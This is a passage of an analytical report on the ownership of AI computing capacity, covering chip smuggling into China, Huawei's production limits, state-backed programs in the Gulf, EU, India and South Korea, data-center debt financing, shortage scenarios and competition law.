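The match is good but not exact, because the customs data continue into 2026 and may count only some of the smuggled chips. They probably do count some, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

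None of these percentages measures state ownership. Epoch AI's "China" category means companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese government, although the distinction is blurry because the country's big telecom operators are state-owned. Governments outside China must own well under 12% of the world's compute, because the roughly 12% held by small owners also includes what neoclouds and ordinary businesses own. Governments and universities owned a much larger share in 2019.

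### How many chips smugglers brought into China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and from evidence of chips reaching buyers in China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The evidence on the first step comes from indictments and investigative journalism, which together cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg reported that tens of thousands of chips seemed to be missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

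Epoch AI then adjusts this total down for allegations that are false or chips that never reached China, and up for smuggling that nobody detected. The second adjustment matters much more:

Smuggled compute = compute in known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Assuming that 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 H100e if investigators found 80% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they found 25%, and 1.5 million if they found 10%. Epoch AI puts the detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of about 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This side of the model gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

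The evidence on the second step comes from China's gray market, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters have found dozens of dealers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the low end, Chinese companies owned about 7% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. At the high end, they owned 14%, most of it smuggled.

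Two earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e in total. But they are weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's number and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

The true figure may be higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million H100e if the chips were all H100s and 1.8 million if all Blackwells, though the total presumably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

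Smuggling has almost no effect on the five-firm share because the smuggled chips were never part of the hyperscalers' holdings. Counting them as Chinese only moves them out of the category of small or unknown owners.

### Huawei's output

Huawei designs most of the AI chips made in China. Somala (2026), in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Huawei's chips would provide the computing capacity of 880,000 H100s (880,000 H100e), less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e. Huawei's best chip performs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the four-year-old H100.

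The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI chip's processor. US export controls prevent Huawei from buying it abroad, and China's own memory makers are only starting to produce it. Somala works out where the memory for this year's chips comes from:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
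| Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, it could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Somala splits the gap into two parts:

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

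2026, Chinese HBM only: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028, Chinese HBM only: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory production grows quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia gets more and more computation out of each gigabyte. Huawei can't easily do the same because its manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the machines to print denser transistors. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. Huawei's output in 2028 would have about 3% of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's.

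Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses these chips, is one of the largest in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power, and should have 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Colossus 2 has about 18 times Horinger's current compute but only seven times its power.

The Horinger campus cost about $79,000 per H100e, roughly two and a half times Colossus 2's cost per H100e. According to an unconfirmed report, Horinger could grow to 50 buildings. If each building held as much on average as the four that should be running by the end of December, the campus would have 1.3 million H100e, still less than Colossus 2 has today.

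Chinese cloud companies also have less to spend. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of a Huawei paper, says that American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI.

Chip supply, however, is probably a tighter limit than money. If the investment ratio still holds, the hyperscalers' $770 billion for 2026 implies Chinese spending of $150 billion to $190 billion. Building data centers for all the chips Huawei makes this year would cost about $70 billion at Horinger's prices. Not all of the spending is for AI, but Chinese companies could evidently still afford more chips than Huawei can supply.

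### Export rules and rented chips

Chinese companies could make up some of the shortfall with imports. In December 2025, the US government said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which counts as one H100e. The conditions are strict, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). An exporter must certify that its sales won't delay American orders and that total shipments to China won't exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US customers. It must also identify the final users and prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips.

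Supporters and critics of these sales agree that the amounts could matter. McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Somala's figures for Huawei are consistent with that. The Institute for Progress adds that H200s need the same manufacturing capacity as Nvidia's newer chips, so while supply is tight, each H200 exported deprives the United States of more compute than China gains.

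So far, the Chinese government has been as much of an obstacle to chip imports as the American government. About 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Releasing the whole stockpile would raise Chinese holdings by nearly a third from their level at the end of 2025.

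The rules are also changing again. In early December, Nanos and colleagues described a new interim rule from the US Commerce Department and several bills that would restrict China further. A forecast that depends on large legal imports through 2030 is therefore risky.

Chinese companies can also rent compute, since they can generally use chips in foreign data centers without breaking the export rules. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is only a ceiling. It is nearly half of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, much of which other customers were using. Even the lower figure would add more than a third to the compute available to Chinese companies, but the chips count as belonging to the cloud companies that rent them out.

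### China's share in 2030

A rough calculation shows how far China's share could move. Chinese companies start with 1.9 million H100e. The calculation assumes that smuggling continues at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year and that the chips in Hong Kong are the only legal imports. Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, so other Chinese designers add about a quarter to Huawei's output.

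In the cautious case, Huawei makes 1 million H100e every year through 2030. In the optimistic case, it stays at that level until 2028 and then grows to 15 million in 2030. That is the middle of the range Somala gives for a very fast expansion of Chinese memory production. The result also depends on what everyone else does:

| Huawei's output | World additions stay near the 2026 level | Nvidia grows as Somala expects until 2028, then stops |
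|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e a year | 6% | 3% |
| 15 million H100e in 2030 | 16% | 8% |

The second column leaves out future TPUs and other non-Nvidia chips made outside China, so its percentages are too high. China's share rises noticeably only if Huawei expands very quickly while the rest of the industry stops growing, and otherwise it falls.

Several analysts are more optimistic about China. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that it will catch up in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. It reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue grew almost 14-fold in nine quarters, to $4.7 billion at the end of 2025, which is faster than Nvidia grew from the same starting point. But much of this growth depended on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix and on processors that TSMC made before a gap in the export controls was closed, and Huawei can't count on either again.

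Huawei is also good at connecting large numbers of chips. Its next system links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This helps developers get more out of weak chips, particularly for models whose parts can run on many chips at once, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. Chinese developers may also improve Huawei's immature software, because they have few alternatives. A share measured in H100e would not include either improvement, so it could understate China's progress.

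The argument is better for the years after 2030. Huawei plans to make up for its less advanced transistors by stacking processor layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China may also learn to build its own advanced chipmaking machines by then, just as American companies run short of electricity. Those possibilities are hard to dismiss, but Huawei's first AI chip with LogicFolding should not arrive until 2030, too late to change much of the stock of compute at the end of that year.

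### The United Arab Emirates and the Iran war

The largest state-sponsored project outside China is in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus there, according to a U.S. Department of Commerce press release (2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, so its chips are close to state-owned.

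The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE. None of it was running in mid-November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch expects 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt around January 2028, when the site would have about 2 million H100e. G42 will probably own the chips, and OpenAI will use them. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the site will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and company to the most advanced models, so the country would get much of its benefit as a customer of OpenAI.

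Chip supply may limit the project more than construction does. Reported export agreements seem to allow G42 or Oracle to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the Emirates. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, the first 200 megawatts would use one year's allowance. The other 800 megawatts would need about 200,000 of the faster Rubin chips, or two more years' allowance. In return for access, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites.

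The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, has made the later phases much less certain. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

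Emirati officials now expect to spread the remaining 4 gigawatts over several locations. They are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defenses, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters, in an article published by The Straits Times, could not determine how the changes would affect costs and timelines. The changes will almost certainly make each gigawatt more expensive, and a dispersed network is less useful than one campus for very large training runs, though it would suit inference well.

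The war seems to have had less effect on the first gigawatt. But Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site, taken in November 2025 before the fighting, shows only the buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Epoch AI based the December date partly on a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman that is more than a year late.

A longer conflict could also affect ownership in the United States, because Gulf funds have invested heavily in American AI projects. In April, Epoch AI thought that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the global buildout but could disrupt this investment.

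### Saudi Arabia

Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, owns the country's program. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. In September, it was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors.

At Bernstein's current price, 6 gigawatts would cost about $237 billion. If Humain borrowed four dollars for every dollar it raised, as a neocloud might, raising $2.5 billion would let it buy about a third of a gigawatt.

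The US government decides how many Nvidia chips Humain can have. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to Humain equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 90,000 H100e. Humain would own these chips and rent out their capacity. Some of its other plans involve American companies. For example, it agreed to develop a site of more than 500 megawatts with xAI, now part of SpaceX. Any chips SpaceX brought there would count as SpaceX's.

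### Europe, India and South Korea

The European Union's main program is for AI gigafactories, large data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five of them. Private consortia would own and run them, and governments would cover up to about a third of the cost in return for computing time for public users. The formal call for bids had not opened by the end of 2025, so none could have been running by then.

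Five gigafactories full of Blackwell chips would have 1.25 million H100e, less than Colossus 2 has now. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, from the Federal Reserve, puts all clusters planned in the EU through 2030, including private projects, at about 2.6 million H100e, compared with 41 million in the United States.

India has chosen to subsidize the use of chips instead of buying them. Private cloud companies had supplied about 38,000 GPUs to the government's IndiaAI Mission by late 2025, and the government pays part of the price when start-ups and researchers rent them. Google announced a gigawatt-scale site in Visakhapatnam in 2025, which will bring far more compute to India. Any chips Google owns there will increase India's share of compute when measured by location, and Google's when measured by ownership.

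South Korea's government ordered about 13,000 chips in 2025 and has local cloud companies run them, mainly for Korean companies and universities. In October of that year, Nvidia announced it would supply over 260,000 GPUs to the country, with about 50,000 for the government's program and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Naver.

| Program | Announced | Working in late 2026 | Owner of the chips | Operator | First use |
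|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE campus | 5 GW | None in mid-November | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle, for the first gigawatt | OpenAI |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | Over 6 GW | Unclear | Humain or its partners | Humain and its partners | Customers who rent it |
| EU gigafactories | About 500,000 chips | None | Private consortia with public funding | The consortia | Shared between companies and public users |
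| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs | Most of it | Private cloud companies | Private cloud companies | Indian start-ups and researchers |
| South Korea | About 50,000 GPUs | About 13,000 ordered in 2025 | The government | Private cloud companies | Korean companies and universities |

### Whether these programs could move world shares

The Federal Reserve's mid-2025 data, which leave out China's plans, include about 33 million H100e planned outside the United States and the EU by 2030, over 40% of the total. But more than 90% of that compute was due after 2027, and most projects due that late exist only on paper. Since mid-2025, the United States' share of new compute has risen.

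The next table converts the five programs into H100e, using Stargate UAE's planned ratio of compute to power for the Gulf projects. The middle column includes all of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt and the chips Humain has permission to buy:

| Program | Under construction, licensed or ordered (million H100e) | Everything announced (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.1 | 12.1 |
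| EU gigafactories | 0 | 1.3 |
| India and South Korea | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **2.2** | **23.7** |
| **Share of a 2030 stock of 185 million** | **1.2%** | **13%** |

If all the planned capacity were built, these governments and the companies they sponsor would own about half the share of the world's compute that Google had at the end of 2025. If only the capacity now under way were built, their share would be about 1%, or less if annual additions keep growing. Part of that might not count as theirs, because Oracle may buy some of the chips for Stargate UAE, which would raise the hyperscalers' share instead.

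The Emirates have the best chance of doing better than this, since they have the money, the land and a tenant, but the American export allowance limits how many chips they can buy. If the allowance stayed at 100,000 chips a year and all of them were Rubins from 2027 to 2030, the country would add about 3.5 million H100e to its first 200 megawatts, bringing its total to 2% of the world's stock. To become one of the five largest owners, G42 would need the US government to let it buy several times as many chips.

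## What a slowdown or shortage would do to ownership

Export rules limit how fast the Emirates and China can add chips. Lenders, suppliers, local voters and competition authorities could slow other owners, but the five-firm share would change only if the slowdown hit some owners harder than others.

### How the buildout is borrowed for

Hyperscalers sell bonds and repay them from general income, while neoclouds borrow against particular chips and customer contracts. A growing share of the money goes through special purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to borrow, buy a site or its chips, and lease them to the company that uses them. The user's promise to pay rent supports the loan, but the loan may not appear among the user's debts.

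The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, and about 40% of the capital expenditure that Epoch AI projected for the five hyperscalers. Goldman Sachs estimates $250 billion for fiscal 2026 and $420 billion for 2027, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026).

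The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The total includes future rent and equipment orders, so it is not a forecast of losses, and the Bank of England counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is now more likely to spread to another. For example, a bank that lost money on a loan to a neocloud might stop lending for Anthropic's TPUs, even if Anthropic was paying its bills.

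The interest rate depends mostly on who stands behind the debt. This table uses the rates that Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, took from company filings:

| Financing | Interest rate | What the lender relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's convertible notes | 0.75% | Amazon's credit, plus the right to swap the notes for shares |
| CoreWeave's loan for chips that serve Meta | 7% | Meta's contract |
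| SpaceX's chip lease | 8.28% | SpaceX's credit |
| Chip loans that CoreWeave guarantees | 9–15% | CoreWeave and the chips |
| Fermi's equipment loans | 12.3–16.9% | Power equipment at a campus with no firm tenant |

SpaceX signed its lease in December 2026. A company managed by the investment firm Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of chips, which is more than CoreWeave's entire debt. SpaceX will pay 15% of the cost up front and the rest over almost five years. Under this report's definition, SpaceX will own the chips.

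### The credit squeeze of late 2026

Investors became much more cautious in October, when inflation was higher than expected, interest rates rose, and CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels. In Reuters' *Analysts react to Coreweave debt woes, AI selloff* (2026), one analyst attributed this to interest rates rather than weaker demand for AI, and thought the risk lay with companies that borrow against chips whose future value they can't control.

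By early November, some banks were reluctant to finance new AI deals even with a guarantee from a company like Google. Reuters found that the pullback was sharpest for neoclouds and independent data center operators. Nebius dropped plans for a high-yield bond but got a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. Banks in Asia had another reason to hold back, because new US chip restrictions could hurt their customers, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026).

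Hyperscalers pay more to borrow too, but they can easily afford it. The extra interest they pay on ten-year bonds, compared with government bonds, had risen by about half a percentage point since the start of the year. On $420 billion of new bonds, that increase would cost them $2.1 billion a year, about 1% of what Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026.

Nvidia's support for smaller buyers also became less certain. Jensen Huang left as chief executive in November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. By then Nvidia had committed more than $170 billion to help its customers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Kress will probably cut back on this financing. Nvidia and six financial institutions also planned a platform to raise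 over $500 billion for AI infrastructure, but had signed only non-binding agreements by November, according to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋刚下台，新CEO就做了一个违背祖训的决定* (2026).

Contracts Nvidia has already signed bind it whoever is in charge, so the view quoted in a Fortune headline, that Nvidia's guarantee was worth less than it had been a week earlier, seems exaggerated for those contracts (Gioino, 2026, *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'*). But the Ohio guarantee takes effect only when financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*). A project that needs the guarantee to get started therefore can't fully rely on it, and neoclouds without such a contract have even less to show their lenders.

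Borrowers with a rich customer can still get loans, but those that rely on less certain support have more trouble. At the end of November, CoreWeave was seeking $4.3 billion against its Meta contract, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). ZanKore, an Indonesian company whose promised support from Nvidia was not yet final, missed its October target for spreading a $3.1 billion loan among several lenders.

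The effect of a squeeze on ownership depends on who stops buying. Suppose the world has 53 million H100e, of which the five hyperscalers own 70%, neoclouds 10% and everyone else 20%. In a normal year, they buy another 33 million in the same proportions. The table shows their shares after one abnormal year:

| What changes | Hyperscalers | Neoclouds | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys half as much | 70% | 10% | 20% |
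| Neoclouds buy half as much, and hyperscalers take the spare chips | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Everyone except the hyperscalers buys half as much | 74% | 9% | 17% |
| Only the hyperscalers buy half as much | 65% | 12% | 23% |

The second row is closest to what lenders did in late 2026. The third is a wider squeeze that also affects SpaceX, AI developers and government-backed companies. The scenario in the last row could happen if shareholders forced the hyperscalers to cut spending while other buyers could still borrow. That would be unusual, because lenders trust the hyperscalers more. Even these large changes move the hyperscalers' share by only two to five percentage points in a year.

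### If rents fell by a third

The squeeze has come while chip rents are high. Nvidia's B200 chip rented for an estimated $9.52 an hour in the week to November 28, up 4.7% from the week before, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A fall in rents would hurt all owners, and those heavily in debt could lose their chips.

Suppose two companies each buy $1 billion of chips, rent them out for $350 million a year and spend $100 million a year on running them. One pays cash. The other borrows 70% of the price at 11% and repays the loan over four and a half years, similar to the terms of a CoreWeave loan from August 2026. Its yearly payment is:

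$700 million × 0.11 ÷ (1 − 1.11^−4.5) = $205 million

| | Cash buyer | Borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Own money invested | $1 billion | $300 million |
| Yearly loan payment | None | $205 million |
| Cash left each year, rent of $350 million | $250 million | $45 million |
| Cash left each year, rent of $233 million | $133 million | −$72 million |

If the chips last six years and rents stay low, the cash buyer gets back only $800 million of its $1 billion. It still keeps the chips, because running them brings in more than it costs. The borrower earns the same from its chips but has to find another $72 million a year or default.

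The borrower can't pay its lender if rents fall by more than 13%. Lowering the interest rate to 7% would raise that limit only to 18%, because most of each payment goes toward principal. CoreWeave writes off its equipment over six years but repays these loans in about four and a half, so loan payments take most of the cash in the early years. Once the loan is repaid, the borrower keeps everything the chips earn.

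A fall in market rents would reduce CoreWeave's income only when its long contracts expired or customers failed to pay. SpaceX's income could fall within months, because Anthropic can end its contract with 90 days' notice. But SpaceX has much stronger credit than CoreWeave and uses some of its chips itself.

### Whether a bust would consolidate ownership

Suppose rents fall and the borrower defaults after a year. A buyer that expects the chips to earn $133 million a year for the five remaining years and wants a 10% return would pay up to $505 million for them. The borrower still owes about $570 million, so the lender loses some money and the borrower loses its whole investment.

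Many people think hyperscalers would be the buyers, because they have cash or can borrow it cheaply and can use the chips for their own products while there are few customers. Many also expect a crisis among neoclouds. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* is mainly about how many neoclouds the market and Nvidia can support. クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) reports a forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will struggle to stay independent. Most neoclouds are small, though, so 80% of the companies could own much less than 80% of the neoclouds' chips.

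A bust could instead spread ownership by making chips cheap. A buyer who pays $505 million can profit at the rents that ruined the first owner. Hyperscalers might not want these chips, because they too would have idle capacity if demand fell, and they might prefer to fill their buildings with newer, more efficient machines. A private investment fund, a Gulf company or an AI developer with cash could take over the chips along with the lease on the building.

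The second view is plausible, but it doesn't imply a lower five-firm share. If a neocloud fails and another small company buys its chips, the five largest owners hold as much as before. If a hyperscaler buys them, the share rises. The share would fall only if the large owners sold some of their chips or bought fewer new ones.

The outcome therefore depends on the type of bust. If credit becomes scarce while customers still want compute, hyperscalers have good reason to buy, and ownership becomes more concentrated. If demand itself collapses, hyperscalers will probably cut their purchases, and the five-firm share could fall or stay the same. Even then, new owners would gain share only if someone would still finance them.

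Oracle could fail in either case, because it is a hyperscaler with large debts. If Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta bought all its compute, those four would own 71% of the world's total, the same share they and Oracle held together at the end of 2025. CoreWeave would then become the fifth-largest owner, and the top five's share would rise to about 75%.

### Shortages of memory and packaging

An AI chip needs fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor so that data can move between them quickly. Only a few factories can supply either, so chip designers reserve capacity long in advance.

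Nvidia had $390 billion of purchase commitments at the end of October 2026, about six times its profit for that quarter, and it has agreed to buy memory from SK hynix over the long term, according to 虎嗅网. A company planning its first AI chip can't match that. In a shortage, this probably happens:

1. Memory and packaging suppliers give priority to Nvidia and other designers with large advance orders.
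2. Smaller designers get fewer parts, so companies that hoped to use their own chips have to keep buying Nvidia's.
3. Nvidia decides which customers get its chips first, and may favor those that can pay deposits or already have a building with power.
4. Rents rise, because customers compete for the compute that already exists.

The third step favors hyperscalers and SpaceX, but neoclouds can also prepay if their customers fund it, as CoreWeave's do. Google is better protected than most because it can get TPUs through Broadcom, although TPUs need the same scarce parts. Microsoft and Meta, whose own chips are less established, would depend more on Nvidia.

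Higher rents help all existing owners, including the weakest. If a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100e, its late-November rental price was a little over $4 per H100e-hour, while SemiAnalysis put a neocloud's cost for an H100 at $1.55 per hour. A shortage can therefore keep an inefficient neocloud in business while stopping it from growing. Its share of the world's compute would shrink slowly, without a bankruptcy or takeover.

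Nvidia could offset this by sending more chips to small buyers. But Huxiu reports that Kress wants to support only financially sound, leading companies from now on. If CoreWeave still qualifies, that would help it more than dozens of smaller neoclouds.

### Shortages of electricity

PJM, which runs the power grid in Ohio, Virginia and several neighboring states, holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power plants. Its auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for a reliable supply, according to AIAIAI.FYI's map *AI data centers near you*. That is nearly as much power as seven one-gigawatt data centers would draw. The shortfall makes grid connections harder to get, though new data centers are still allowed.

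One solution to a power shortage is for companies to generate their own electricity. SpaceX does this at Colossus 2 and is preparing to build a factory for turbine blades, according to a headline published alongside The Information's *Why CoreWeave Is The Best Neocloud Buy*. Very few companies can afford this. Fermi's interest rates of 12.3% to 16.9% show how expensive private power can be for a developer without a firm tenant.

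Owners of working sites can also get more compute from the power they already have, while newcomers have no site to upgrade. An owner that replaced its Blackwell chips with chips as efficient as those Epoch AI expects at the New Mexico campus would have about 2.4 times as much compute without a new grid connection, though it might need to rebuild the cooling. A power shortage is therefore better for existing owners than a chip shortage, because a company can buy chips with cash but may wait years for a grid connection.

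### Local opposition and restrictions

In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. In a Pew survey from the summer, 54% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. People can oppose a nearby site without wanting a national limit, but local opposition could still matter because councils and state regulators control many of the permits.

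Some local governments, such as Lordstown's, have already acted. AIAIAI.FYI lists eight contested, blocked or canceled projects, compared with 96 large sites running or under construction. The list of eight is a hand-checked selection, so the true number is probably higher.

The pressure increased with the November 2026 elections, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they were on the ballot, according to Gioino's *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that candidates who favored restrictions also won, and that OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for its 2027 capacity.

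OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company will keep expanding in Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). Two days after the midterm elections, the company promised to cover its own power bills and post financial guarantees. The two reports are compatible, because a company can review its schedule and still expand. Gioino argues that the elections made the buildout more expensive but did not stop it.

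Such limits usually protect companies that already have sites. The hyperscalers and SpaceX own seven of the largest U.S. sites in the directory of existing sites, and they plan to roughly double those sites' combined power. About four-fifths of the planned growth is at the hyperscalers' sites. If no new sites could be built but these expansions went ahead, the hyperscalers' share of new capacity would probably exceed their 71% share of the existing stock. OpenAI's planned campuses in Georgia and Ohio would be much more exposed to the limits.

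Restrictions can also affect existing owners. A rule that stopped expansions or made large users pay for new power lines would hurt the owners with the biggest expansion plans. The investment bank Baird named Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that construction delays or moratoriums could harm. Both need to finish new sites to serve customers who have already signed contracts.

Newcomers may still get around local restrictions. *US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026) reports that Nvidia is turning toward refitting small existing facilities. A neocloud could install chips in many such buildings, which would suit inference well. Companies can also build abroad, but a hyperscaler that moves a project there still owns the chips. In most cases, then, local restrictions favor established owners, most strongly when they ban new sites but let existing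 ones expand.

### Competition and cloud law

The main legal measures in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom affect ownership in very different ways:

| Measure | Status | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control in the US, EU and UK | In force | Can block a takeover |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses | Opened in late 2024 | None unless it leads to a case |
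| EU Data Act | Applies since September 2025; fees for switching cloud provider due to end in January 2027 | None directly |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services opened in November 2025 | Mostly none |
| UK digital markets regime | In July 2025, an inquiry recommended investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | Mostly none |

Merger control would matter most after a bust. Under the 2023 US guidelines, authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. If Microsoft has 17% of the world's compute and CoreWeave has 4.3%, a Microsoft takeover of CoreWeave would raise the HHI by 2 × 17 × 4.3, or about 146 points. But the index would still be around 1,400, too low for the presumption to apply.

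The answer would be different if the authorities counted only compute for rent, meaning all of Microsoft's, Amazon's and Oracle's compute, half of Google's, and everything that neoclouds own. In that narrower market, the HHI would be about 1,900 and CoreWeave's share about 8%. A takeover of CoreWeave by Microsoft would add about 450 points to the HHI, and one by Oracle about 160, so both would be presumed harmful. These shares are rough, because Microsoft and Amazon use some of their compute themselves, but the choice of market could decide the case.

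Regulators might be more willing to approve the purchase of a bankrupt neocloud than a healthy one. US guidelines allow a "failing firm" defense when a company can't pay its debts or reorganize and has looked in good faith for a buyer that would harm competition less. The EU and UK have similar rules. A reasonable offer from an investment fund could weaken this defense. Merger control doesn't apply when a hyperscaler orders new chips from Nvidia, which is how the five largest owners acquired most of their compute.

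The other measures mainly change the terms of access. The EU Data Act makes it easier for a customer to move from Amazon to a smaller provider, but Amazon keeps its chips and can rent them to someone else. If the European Commission designates a cloud service as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, its owner takes on extra duties, such as helping customers take their data elsewhere. The UK regime lets the competition authority write rules for a company with lasting market power. None of these measures generally requires an owner to rent scarce AI chips to a rival.

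Access rules could affect ownership indirectly. If they made it easier for customers to switch providers, neoclouds might win more contracts, borrow against them and buy more chips. This would take years, and easier switching would do little for developers like Anthropic that already use several providers.

The EU has stronger powers, but they are harder to use. If a gatekeeper repeatedly breaks the rules, the EU can temporarily ban it from making acquisitions or require it to sell part of its business. A forced sale of data centers would directly lower the five-firm share, but the authorities would first have to establish the violations, and the company could then appeal. Such a case would be unlikely to transfer many chips to new owners before the end of 2030.

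## Forecasts of ownership shares to 2030

A credit squeeze or chip shortage in 2027 will affect the five-firm share in 2030 only if it changes who buys chips in later years. Several published forecasts give some evidence about who those buyers will be, though most predict something other than ownership of AI chips.

### The AI 2027 forecast

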